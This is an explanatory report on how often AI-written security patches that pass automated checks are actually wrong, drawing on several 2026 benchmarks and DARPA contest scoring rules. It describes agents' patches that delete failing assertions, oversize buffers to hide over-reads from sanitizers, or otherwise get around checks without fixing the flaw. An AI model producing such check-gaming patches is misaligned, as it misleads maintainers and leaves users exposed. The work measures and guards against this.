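In the last case, the program took the bits that encode 9.9 for the memory address of a string and tried to read from there. The developers replaced the sum with a direct question about each end:

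```c
if (start_tag < STRING_TAG || end_tag < STRING_TAG)
```

If either end is a number, the function now lists numbers. `range(9.9, '0')` returns the ten values it should.

An AI repair system left the sum alone and added a check just before the program reads the text:

```c
if (Z_TYPE_P(user_start) != IS_STRING) {
    zend_argument_value_error(1, "must be a string");
    RETURN_THROWS();
}
```

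A second check does the same for the other end of the range. The checks remove the crash, but `range(9.9, '0')` now stops with the error that the first argument must be a valid string.

Both patches block the PoV and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. Adding more tests that pass on the faulty version would not have helped, because that version crashed on this combination of types, so no such test could check for the correct output. The developers' patch passes their new test, which compares the output of `range(9.9, '0')` with the expected list, but the generated patch fails it.

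Yu and colleagues conclude that the code and the vulnerability report may not give a repair system enough information, because requirements like this one are often written only in documentation. They suggest supplying the documentation too, which might well have helped here, since the rule about floating-point numbers is short and explicit.

### Wrong results without an error

A user of `range()` at least gets an error message. Other patches let the program carry on and return something wrong.

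Assimp is a library that loads 3D models, whose surfaces consist of flat faces, usually triangles. When one of its loops skipped a face with an invalid index, it failed to advance a counter, and the program later wrote past the end of a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This prevented the overflow, but Shen and colleagues found that it also changed the number and layout of faces in the loaded model. A program that used the library would receive a different shape from the one in the file, with no sign of an error.

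The same can happen on the note server, whose protocol requires it to refuse malformed messages. Suppose a repairer writes this line before the copy:

```c
    if (n > msg_size - 1) n = msg_size - 1;
```

When the PoV declares a length of 200 letters but supplies only three, the patched server reduces the length to three and confirms the note "abc". It can no longer read past the end of any message. But if a faulty connection cuts an honest client's note from 50 letters to three, the server now accepts the fragment as a complete note. The three regression tests can't detect this because none of them sends a malformed message.

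### Disabling a safety check

Programmers often write assertions, which stop the program if a condition that should always hold is false. An assertion can itself become a vulnerability, because an outsider who can send an input that makes the condition false can shut the program down. Even then, the assertion has correctly detected that something went wrong earlier.

Yu and colleagues found some patches that deleted the failing assertion and others that changed a variable just before it so that its condition was true. The program no longer stops, but it continues in a state that its developers thought impossible.

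Suppose the note server stored every message in a buffer of 256 bytes and had an assertion before the copy:

```c
    assert(n <= msg_size - 1);
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, n);
```

The four-byte PoV would make the assertion fail and stop the server. If a patch deleted the assertion, the server would copy 200 bytes, and the sanitizer would report nothing because all 200 lie inside the 256-byte buffer. The regression tests would also pass, so the patch would earn a reward of 1. But only the first three bytes belong to the message. If the server reuses its buffers without clearing them, the other 197 may come from other people's notes. The patch would then have replaced a flaw that let an attacker stop the server with one that lets an attacker read private data.

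An oversized buffer can create the same situation. Yu and colleagues describe patches for out-of-bounds errors that allocated far more memory than the program needed and left the faulty calculation in place. In the original note server, the sanitizer detects the over-read because each message has a buffer of exactly its own length. Enlarging every buffer to 256 bytes would stop the sanitizer from reporting an over-read for any message, because the length byte never exceeds 255. But the server could still send back whatever was in the unused part of the buffer.

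Developers' tests don't reliably catch such patches. On PVBench, 172 of them passed.

According to Le and colleagues, a patch that stops the PoV from working but breaks part of a feature is strictly worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. This is true of the deleted assertion, but it seems too harsh for the generated `range()` patch, which removes the memory error and replaces a crash with an error that a PHP program can catch and handle.

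### When removal is the right repair

Sometimes deleting the faulty code is the correct fix. In a double free, for example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice instead of once, which can let an attacker corrupt memory. Shen and colleagues accept deleting the second release as a proper repair. But if the first release doesn't always happen, the patched program will sometimes fail to release the memory.

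Removing a working feature can also be a sensible emergency measure. When OpenSSL's developers announced the Heartbleed bug in 2014, they released a corrected version and told users who couldn't upgrade immediately to rebuild the library without the heartbeat feature, which contained the flaw. Few users needed the feature, and removing it protected them from Heartbleed until they could upgrade.

Maintainers also remove behaviour permanently. Before PHP 8.3, `range()` accepted arrays as its two ends, and `range([5], [8])` returned a list containing only the number 1. Banyard proposed making such calls throw an error instead, along with several other restrictions. To estimate how much existing code the changes would affect, Banyard examined around 450 uses of the function in the 1,000 most popular PHP packages, checked the less obvious ones by hand, and found that they all seemed valid. The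 proposal needed a two-thirds majority vote of PHP's maintainers and took effect in a new minor version.

The maintainers' change makes `range()` fail with an error when given arrays, and the generated patch makes it fail when given a floating-point number with a digit. Both kinds of call used to return a list. An old test that expected a list from `range([5], [8])` would fail after the maintainers' change, just as a test of `range(9.9, '0')` fails after the generated patch. The test results alone can't show that the maintainers chose the first change and never agreed to the second.

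Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes only vulnerabilities whose official fixes left the program's features unchanged, so their results don't cover cases where the maintainers chose to remove a feature. Shen and colleagues' benchmark compares each patch with a reference patch, which allows for intended changes. A newly discovered flaw has no reference patch, so a scorer can compare the patched program only with the vulnerable version. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't account for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose.

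A repair system could list what its patch removes and ask the maintainers to decide. That would suit an emergency, but the reward would have to wait for their decision.

### How the Cyber Grand Challenge charged for lost functionality

DARPA, the US military's research agency, faced the problem of patches that remove functionality when it ran a contest for programs that found and repaired flaws without human help. In the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The systems received compiled programs with planted flaws, and could submit repaired replacements and proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), which demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited.

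Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. It is very easy to supply a program with perfect security, they note, because a program that does nothing has it. They therefore multiplied three terms:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The score was calculated by multiplying security, evaluation and availability. Security measured whether proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) still worked on the replacement program, and evaluation rewarded a system for its own PoVs. Availability measured how much of the original service remained, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a program that did nothing scored 0 overall however secure it was.

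Availability was the lower of a functionality score and a performance score. To measure functionality, each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with its own rule for judging the program's reply. The functionality score fell faster than the share of tests the replacement program passed.

To score performance, the organisers measured how much more processor time and memory the replacement used and how much larger its file was. They divided the file growth by four, then based the score on the largest of the three figures. If a replacement used 12% more processor time and 4% more memory, and its file was 40% larger, the file growth would count as 10% and the score would be based on the 12%. In the 2015 qualifying event, the first 10% of overhead carried no penalty, and a replacement with an overhead of 100% or more scored 0. The final allowed only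 5% without penalty and also measured elapsed time. The organisers compared each replacement with a version that contained the official patch, as DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* explains, so a system wasn't penalised for slowing that any good repair would cause.

Lost functionality can be hard to measure when a patch blocks an attack by corrupting the data the attacker wants. One kind of PoV in the final had to leak four bytes from a page of secret data, and a patch could have defeated it by scrambling the page. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* urged authors to have their programs use the secret data in normal operation, for example as a list of login details or the map of a maze, so that scrambling it would make the tests fail. Ordinary regression tests are rarely designed to catch this kind of cheating.

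The performance penalty worked less well. It was meant to favour small, targeted repairs over general defences, which protect a whole program but slow it down. The test programs were so small that a team could lose its entire score for even a modest increase in memory, so the organisers padded them with an embedded PDF file and a calculation over its contents, both unrelated to the service. Price and colleagues report that teams could find and remove this padding, then use the saved time and memory for general defences. Many replacements used fewer resources than the originals.

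The final also made it expensive to patch at all. A replaced program was unavailable for one of the contest's 96 rounds and scored 0 in that round. The organisers no longer ran the authors' PoVs, so an unpatched program lost points only if a competitor managed to attack it. The basic scores, before a multiplier of 100, were:

| What a system submitted | Qualifying event | Final, per round |
|---|---|---|
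| The original program, unchanged | 0 | 2, or 1 if a competitor's attack succeeded |
| A program that did nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect patch | 2 | 2, after one round at 0 |
| A perfect patch and a working PoV | 4 | Up to 4, after one round at 0 |

If a program was under attack, a competitor who installed a perfect patch lost 1 point in that round and gained 1 in every later round in which the attack would have worked. If nobody could attack the program, the competitor lost 2 points and gained nothing. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, so patching in advance would usually lose points.

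fuzyll calculated in *The Only Winning Move* (2016) that a system that did nothing for the entire final would have scored 258,500 and finished third. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042. The calculation may overestimate the idle system's score, since some PoVs that failed against patched programs might have worked on unpatched ones. The qualifying event did not reward inaction, because a replacement had to block at least one of the challenge authors' PoVs to score. Price and colleagues suggest that also using those PoVs in the final might have given the teams more reason to patch.

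## How often accepted patches turn out to be wrong

The wrong patches to nDPI and PHP show that mistakes are possible. Three studies from 2026 measured how often they happen by applying a stronger check to patches that had passed an automatic one. The key figure is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted patches that the stronger check rejects. If a model writes 100 patches, 60 pass the first check, and 24 of those fail the second, the false discovery rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The 40 patches that failed the first check don't count because they would have earned no reward.

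For most combinations of agent and model in the three studies, between a third and a half of accepted patches were wrong. But the definition of "wrong" differs between studies, and a patch that meets it isn't always insecure.

### Rerunning the developers' tests

PVBench, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, contains 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects. The projects include PHP, the V8 JavaScript engine and CPython, the standard program for running Python code. The researchers kept a flaw only if they could reproduce it and its fix came with a test written by a developer.

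A developer's test usually starts from the PoV and adds a statement of what the program should do with it. The form depends on the program:

- exiv2 reads the information stored in image files, and its tests compare what the program prints with a saved copy.
- HDF5 is a library for scientific data, so its tests are short programs that call its functions and check the values they return.
- CPython's tests are Python scripts that check their own results. One passes an invalid argument to a function that used to crash and requires Python to report a `TypeError`.

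Yu and colleagues ran three repair tools, each with two models, five times on every flaw. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all attempts.

| Tool | Model | Passed the basic check | Also passed the developers' tests | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
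| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |
| All | | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

The wrong patches clustered on particular flaws. Each flaw could receive up to 30 patches, and a patch was accepted if it passed the basic check. For 65 of the 209 flaws, every accepted patch also passed the developers' tests. For 59, every accepted patch failed them. Another 71 had some accepted patches that passed and some that failed, and 14 had no accepted patches. Yu and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the flaw and much less on the tool.

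Thirty attempts at each of the 59 flaws produced no patch that passed the developers' tests. The clustering also makes the overall rate less certain than a sample of 2,952 patches might suggest, because a different choice of 209 flaws could have changed the rate by several percentage points.

Accepted patches were wrong more often for some types of flaw, including null-pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Yu and colleagues suggest that models add a null check, the standard remedy, without looking for the underlying mistake. Assertion failures that an outsider can trigger were the hardest type to repair, but the accepted patches for them passed the developers' tests more often. That pass rate probably overstates how many were correct, because the developers' tests missed some patches that had simply deleted the assertion.

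### What the reviewers found

Yu and colleagues read all 1,250 rejected patches and sorted them by cause:

- **Specification violations (680 patches, 54%)** changed the right part of the program but made it behave in a way its specification doesn't allow, as the generated `range()` patch did.
- **Wrong root causes (515 patches, 41%)** changed a different function from the one the developers had repaired.
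- **Poor coding practice (55 patches, 4%)** covers mistakes of technique. One patch to the LLVM compiler tested for overflow by adding two signed numbers and checking that the sum was larger than the first. C++ doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does and delete the check.

These categories are rough. A repair in a different function can be sound, although every patch in the second group had failed a test. The review also has no category for good patches that the test wrongly rejected, so it can't show how many there were.

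The researchers also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests with the developers' own fixes.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct, but the repair needs more time or memory | 56 | 3.3% |
| Correct, but less clearly so to someone reading the code | 208 | 12.2% |
| Gets around a check without repairing the program | 172 | 10.1% |

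Only the last group is wrong. The second group includes a CPython patch that cleared every entry in a list before use, whereas the developers' fix recorded how many entries were ready. Yu and colleagues say such a patch isn't necessarily worse than the developers'. Counting the last group's 172 patches as errors raises the overall share of wrong patches to 48.2%. The researchers each sorted the patches independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

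### Three generations of Claude

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from spring 2025, so PVBench provides little evidence about later models. Le and colleagues published a similar comparison in October 2026 that included two newer models. They used 112 bugs, 62 in Go projects, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. The open-source agent OpenCode attempted each bug once with each model. The scorer replayed every PoV ten times, ran the regression tests, then added the developers' test and ran the suite again.

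| Model | Blocked the PoV | Passed the regression tests | Passed the developers' tests | Blocked the PoV but failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (33%) |

Opus 4.7 failed less than 10% of the tasks when its patches were checked only by replaying PoVs, but almost 40% when they were checked with the developers' tests. Regression results were nearly the same across models, which is unsurprising because a patch that does nothing would also pass those tests.

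In Le and colleagues' figures, success on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points from the first model to the last, while success on the PoVs rose by 12 or 13. This contradicts their statement that the developers' test results improved much more slowly than the PoV results. The PoV results had less room to improve, but the newest model's accepted patches look more reliable than the oldest's. The evidence is modest because each model had only one attempt per bug. If the two models' accepted patches were equally reliable, a difference as large as that between 44% and 33% would still arise about one time in eight.

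The information an agent received affected the number of accepted patches much more than their quality. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, giving Sonnet 4.0 instructions for building and testing the project raised the number of patches that blocked the PoV from 18 to 23, and the number that passed the developers' tests from 7 to 9. The false discovery rate was 61% with or without the instructions.

In Go, where each PoV is a short readable program, showing it to the agent raised the number of patches that blocked the PoV from 43 to 59 out of 62. But only four more patches passed the developers' tests, so the false discovery rate rose from 40% to 49%. In C and C++, where most PoVs are raw input files, showing them to the agent changed neither the number of patches that blocked the PoV nor the false discovery rate. The agent already had a crash report that indicated where the program had failed.

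These subsets are small and the results come from single runs, so the exact rates aren't reliable. But the results are consistent with a readable PoV helping an agent pass the PoV check much more than it helps the agent work out what the maintainers want.

Le and colleagues' C and C++ results don't independently confirm PVBench's, because all ten of their C and C++ projects also appear in PVBench, both collections include the `range()` bug, and two researchers worked on both studies. Their Go and Rust bugs add new evidence that the problem isn't confined to languages where memory errors are common. With Sonnet 4.0 and build instructions, the rate was 40% in Go and 33% in Rust.

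### Comparing a patched program with a reference

A developer's test usually covers only a few inputs. PATCHBENCH, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, checks each patch on many more. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers prepared a reference patch and collected test inputs as follows:

1. They ran a directed fuzzer on the vulnerable program for ten minutes. It starts from the PoV, follows the same path through the program up to a chosen point, and then tries other branches. This produced a median of 33 new PoVs per flaw, along with harmless inputs that run the code near the flaw.
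2. They ran an ordinary, undirected fuzzer for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program. It added a median of four new PoVs.
3. They ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the reference version. An input that triggered the reported crash only in the vulnerable program became an additional PoV. One that triggered no sanitizer error in either became a harmless input.

An agent's patch must pass four checks to solve a task. No PoV, old or new, may trigger a sanitizer error. No harmless input may trigger one either, since that would mean the patch had introduced a new flaw. The patched program must also produce the same output as the reference version on the harmless inputs, such as a decoded image or a file written to disk. The researchers discarded inputs for which the reference version itself gave varying results. Finally, the patched program must pass every project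 test that the reference version passes.

The note server's cap at 100 would fail on a new PoV with a smaller number and on a harmless message with a longer note.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, and the table shows five of them. "All PoVs" includes those that the fuzzers found.

| Agent and model | Blocked the original PoV | Blocked all PoVs | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
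| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, agents blocked the original PoV 1.83 times as often as they solved the task, so about 45% of the patches that blocked the PoV did not solve the task.

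The fuller checks also changed the ranking. GPT-5 came fourth of the 11 on the original PoVs but eighth on solved tasks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from eighth to sixth. GPT-5 led Gemini by 18 percentage points on the original PoVs but solved 90 tasks to Gemini's 94. That difference of four tasks isn't strong evidence that Gemini is better.

Of Codex's 213 patches, 207 blocked the original PoV, and 174 of those also blocked the additional PoVs. Of these, 144 passed the project's tests and caused no sanitizer errors on harmless inputs. Comparing outputs ruled out another 18, leaving 126.

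When Shen and colleagues left out the output comparison, the average share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points, with a range from 4.7 to 11.3 across the agents. Two good patches might reasonably handle the "harmless" inputs differently, since these come from fuzzers and many are probably malformed. To check whether the comparison was too strict, the researchers inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and judged that none had properly repaired the flaw.

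Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of solved tasks only from 59.2% to 61.5%, which suggests that the agents' failures were not mainly due to a lack of budget. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

### What a failed developer's test means

When a patch fails a developer's test, the patched program has done something the maintainers didn't expect, which may or may not be a security problem. The developer's test imagined earlier for the note server requires an error when the number 200 arrives with three letters. The patch that shortens the note to "abc" fails this test, even though the server can no longer read past the end of any message. The cap at 100 passes but still lets an attacker steal memory with a smaller number.

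Some tests are also stricter than security requires. One exiv2 test in PVBench passes only if the program exits with code 253 and prints a particular sentence saying that the file contains no Exif data. A test for libxml2, a library that reads XML documents, checks the full wording of an error message. The CPython test mentioned earlier would reject a patch that raised a `ValueError` instead of the `TypeError` the developers chose.

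Sometimes a scorer records a failure when the test never ran. Agents often write their own tests and may put them in the same file that the developers changed. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch to the Go web framework Fiber that was recorded as a failure because the scorer couldn't insert the developers' test into the altered file. In one complete run, such collisions affected about 32% of their bugs. They now restore the original test files before adding the developers' test.

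PVBench's 42.3% is not the share of accepted patches that an attacker could still exploit. Many of the 680 patches that violated a specification had probably removed the memory error, but Yu and colleagues didn't try further PoVs on them, so the number that did is unknown.

PATCHBENCH separates the two kinds of failure better. Averaged over the 11 agents, about 21% of the patches that blocked the original PoV still crashed on another PoV. Another 25% blocked every PoV but failed a check on the program's other behaviour. So a little under half of the wrong patches still had a demonstrated memory error.

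Patches that fail only the output comparison aren't necessarily safe. In 15 of the 18 such patches from Codex, the agent had not found the source of the faulty behaviour and had changed code further along, where the symptoms appeared. Bad data that no longer causes a crash in one place may still do harm elsewhere. Whether such a patch is safe matters less for a reward, because a patch that secures a program by breaking it shouldn't earn full marks either.

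### Tests that accept any good patch

Developers write tests to confirm their own fixes, so using those tests to score other patches risks rejecting correct ones, as OpenAI found with many tests in SWE-bench Verified. In CWE-bench, dated November 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing tests meant to accept any correct repair.

The researchers inserted new flaws into real open-source projects and wrote attacks on them, along with tests of the program's normal behaviour. To find mistakes in the tests, they had panels of AI judges examine patches. Each judge could build its own copy of the patched project and run the tests. When the panel's verdict differed from the test results, a person reviewed the patch. Some tests had rejected valid repairs because they relied on the structure of the reference patch, so the researchers replaced them with tests of behaviour.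 Other tests had accepted incomplete repairs, so the researchers added attacks to catch those. The judges had no part in the final scores.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that a lenient scorer makes an agent look more ready to secure code than it is, while an over-strict one penalises good patches for differing from the expected fix. They add that the same applies to any team that uses automatic checks to accept patches.

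These results are more encouraging than PATCHBENCH's. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each succeeded in between 64% and 66%. With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79.2% of the 250 tasks. The agents had no PoV and had to find the flaws themselves, whereas the best agent on PATCHBENCH was given a PoV and a crash report and solved 59.2% of tasks.

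The newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the tasks are also very different. CWE-bench covers 185 types of weakness in eight languages, and only 40 of its 250 tasks concern memory and other resources. It doesn't select flaws with misleading crash stacks. Flaws that researchers insert may also be easier to spot than those that developers overlooked for years.

CWE-bench doesn't yield a false discovery rate. An attempt fails if the agent never finds the flaw, repairs only some of its occurrences or breaks the program, or if the model's provider refuses the request on safety grounds. The main results combine all of these failures, so Opus 5.5's 33% failure rate can't be compared with PVBench's 42%. The researchers have released records of 4,400 attempts on 100 public tasks, which would let others separate at least some of the causes.

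### Why the rates can't be pooled

The three studies each started from a different check and then looked for different mistakes, so the average of their false discovery rates, about 40%, is not a sound estimate of how often accepted patches are wrong.

| Study | First check | Stronger check | Share of accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Build, PoV and regression tests | Developers' tests | 42% |
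| Shen and colleagues | Original PoV | More PoVs, output comparison and project tests | 45% |
| Le and colleagues | PoV | Developers' tests | 33–44%, depending on the model |

The first check in PATCHBENCH is weaker than the basic check because it leaves out the project's tests. The agents' instructions also included commands for building the program and replaying the PoV, but not for running those tests. Some of the wrong patches would therefore have failed the basic check. Codex's false discovery rate can be corrected using the published figures. Of its 22 patches that failed the project's tests, at least 16 had blocked the original PoV. Excluding the patches that did both lowers the rate from 39% to between 32% and 34%. The same correction would lower Le and colleagues' rates by less than five percentage points, because no more than six patches per model failed the regression tests.

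The stronger checks also catch different errors. A developer's test usually checks how the program handles the PoV. PATCHBENCH requires only that a PoV cause no sanitizer error, and it compares outputs only on harmless inputs. It would therefore accept the note server patch that shortens malformed notes, and also the generated `range()` patch unless a project test covered that combination of types. A developer's test would usually miss a patch that fails only on a neighbouring input. A benchmark that used both methods would probably reject more patches than one that used either alone.

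The choice of tasks raises PATCHBENCH's rate, because it includes only flaws that developers fixed outside the crash stack. Shen and colleagues also required that the chain of calls leading to the faulty code share little with the one leading to the crash. In the older SEC-bench collection, only 31% of the flaws had fixes outside the crash stack. If Codex's rate were 39% for those flaws and 10% for the rest (the 10% is an invented figure), its rate over the whole collection would be about 19%.

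The other two studies included only fixes that came with a developer's test, and the effect of this choice is harder to predict. Developers may be more likely to write a test when the right behaviour isn't obvious, which would raise the rate. But projects that test their fixes also tend to have thorough regression tests, which should stop more wrong patches at the first check.

The false discovery rate varies widely even for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 32% in one PVBench tool and 50% in another. On Le and colleagues' C and C++ bugs, which came from some of the same projects, its rate was 61%, though that figure is based on only 23 accepted patches.

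Other studies report similar-looking figures that measure different things. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the best system repaired 53 of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. The remaining 77% isn't a false discovery rate, because it includes every flaw for which the system never produced a passing patch. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches for Java flaws and found 33 that passed the functional tests but left the program exploitable. That is 10% of all the patches, or 29% of the 112 that passed the functional tests. Neither percentage estimates how often the basic check accepts a wrong patch, because that check includes a PoV and would have rejected all 33.

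### Newer models

The false discovery rate fell whenever researchers kept the same agent and replaced its model with a newer one from the same company. Le and colleagues found this for one pair of models in OpenCode, and Shen and colleagues found it for three more pairs in OpenHands.

| Agent | Earlier model | Later model | Change in false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% to 33% |
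| OpenHands | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% to 41% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% to 48% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46% to 43% |

Some of these differences are small, and the Claude comparisons pair a mid-sized model with a larger one. But the newer model did better in all four comparisons, so accepted patches from newer models are probably more trustworthy. Still, at least a third of the accepted patches in each case failed the stronger check.

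The newest models in the three studies that re-graded accepted patches are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. CWE-bench reports success rates for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, but not the share of their accepted patches that were wrong. None of the four papers includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer still.

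## Evidence from the AI Cyber Challenge and the dispute over frontier models' patches

The false discovery rates above come from benchmarks that researchers built to study patches. In August 2025, seven AI systems competed for almost six days to earn points from an automatic patch scorer. A year later, two security companies publicly disputed how often the newest models fix flaws correctly, with figures as far apart as 26% and 86%.

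### How the contest scored a patch

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge succeeded the Cyber Grand Challenge. The competing systems repaired the source code of real C and Java projects, such as curl and Wireshark, and relied heavily on commercial language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results, and its authors include organisers and members of the finalist teams. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits, and the systems ran without human intervention. The scored projects contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers wrote themselves so that the models could not have seen them in training.

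A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a PoV 1 to 2, depending on how quickly the system submitted it. The share of the full points was:

share = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A patch submitted three hours into a twelve-hour task therefore earned 87.5% of 6 points, or 5.25. The organisers valued patches more than PoVs because a patch solves the developer's problem, while a PoV only proves that the problem exists. The weights reflect how much work a submission saves, so patches earned more even though they are harder to verify.

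To score, a patch had to build, pass functionality tests, and stop the organisers' PoVs for that flaw as well as every one that any of the seven teams had submitted. This is much stronger than the basic check, because the system that wrote the patch had never seen most of those PoVs.

In the semifinal, a team needed its own PoV before its patch could score, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers dropped this requirement and pooled everyone's PoVs. Three finalists then tried patching suspected flaws without a PoV. On shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, three systems repaired flaws they had never triggered. Five overflows there were the same mistake repeated in one long function, so a system that recognised the pattern could fix them all together.

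A patch was tested against a more demanding set of PoVs when several teams had attacked the same flaw in different ways. When only the team that wrote the patch had found the flaw, the check included few inputs that the team had not already tried.

### The price of a wrong submission

The scorer multiplied a system's points on each project by a number that depended on its accuracy, the share of its counted submissions that were accurate:

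multiplier = 1 − (1 − accuracy)^4

This was lenient. A system that was wrong half the time lost 6% of its points on that project, and one that was wrong 60% of the time lost 13%. Suppose a system already had 12 points from a correct PoV, a correct patch and a correct report linking them, and was considering a speculative patch for another flaw. If the patch failed, accuracy would fall to 75% and the system would lose about 0.05 points. If it worked, the system would gain up to 6, so even a 1% chance of success could make the guess worth submitting. The penalty became large only when a system submitted many wrong guesses. With three right and nine wrong submissions, it would lose 32% of its points.

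A patch that failed the functionality tests earned no points, but the scorer left it out of the accuracy calculation. The organisers reasoned that developers' own testing would catch such a patch, and that a repair system might not have access to all of a project's tests. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, by contrast, a replacement that lost functionality directly reduced the score.

The table shows how the finalists did. The numbers of accurate patches follow from the published totals and percentages.

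| System | Final score | Accurate patches, out of those counted | Points lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 31 of 37 (84%) | 0.1% |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 19 of 24 (79%) | 0.3% |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 20 of 63 (32%) | 7.2% |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 8.1% |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 0.1% |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 10.7% |

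RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup, so it would have come second without the penalty. But most of the difference between the teams' scores had little to do with patch quality. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to stability. Several systems crashed or stalled partway through, possibly because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space.

The scorer also counted duplicate patches as inaccurate. If two patches repaired the same flaw, it credited only one, however good the other was. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted most of their inaccurate patches in bursts on one or two projects, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. A patch still counted as accurate if it changed the program's behaviour in a way the tests didn't cover. Artiphishell's score of 11 out of 11 is also less impressive than it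 looks, because a system with a true accuracy of 76% would get that score about one time in twenty.

### What experts found in patches that passed

Outside the contest, Zhang and colleagues examined patch quality more closely by running two agents on the same 63 flaws. They used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents inside Atlantis. At least two security experts cross-checked the verdict on each patch.

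| Agent | Patches that passed every automatic check | Correct, according to the experts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

Across the two agents, 46 of 110 accepted patches (42%) were wrong. The gap between the agents is too small to show that one was better. The combined rate happens to match the figure from PVBench, where the stronger check was the developers' tests rather than expert review.

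Many of the mistakes resemble those on the note server. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, some patches confused the length a packet declares with a length the program had already verified. When a malicious file could send a Java program into an endless loop, agents often capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped an over-read but gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong colour, because it mishandled neighbouring pixels needed for the conversion to RGB. In systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, an agent removed a call that released memory, which caused a memory leak.

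Most of the flaws the agents repaired correctly were textbook cases, such as a missing bounds check whose location the sanitizer report gave directly.

The range sometimes quoted from the study, that 16% to 38% of patches were semantically incorrect, appears to mix two measures. Experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong, which is the 38%. The 16% seems to come from Atlantis, where the contest's scorer counted 6 of 37 submissions as inaccurate under its own rules. The similar figure for Buttercup is 21%. The range also leaves out MultiRetrieval's 46%, the highest rate of wrong patches the experts found.

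The contest accuracies don't show that most finalists produced semantically incorrect patches less often than the two stand-alone agents, although Zhang and colleagues cite them as evidence of this. The contest figures count duplicates as errors, leave out patches that failed functionality tests and miss any fault that the tests missed. The error rates they imply could therefore be higher or lower than the share of wrong patches that experts would have found. Shen and colleagues report that on PATCHBENCH, where Atlantis faced the same checks as other agents, it blocked 92.0% of the original PoVs but solved only 48.4% of the tasks.

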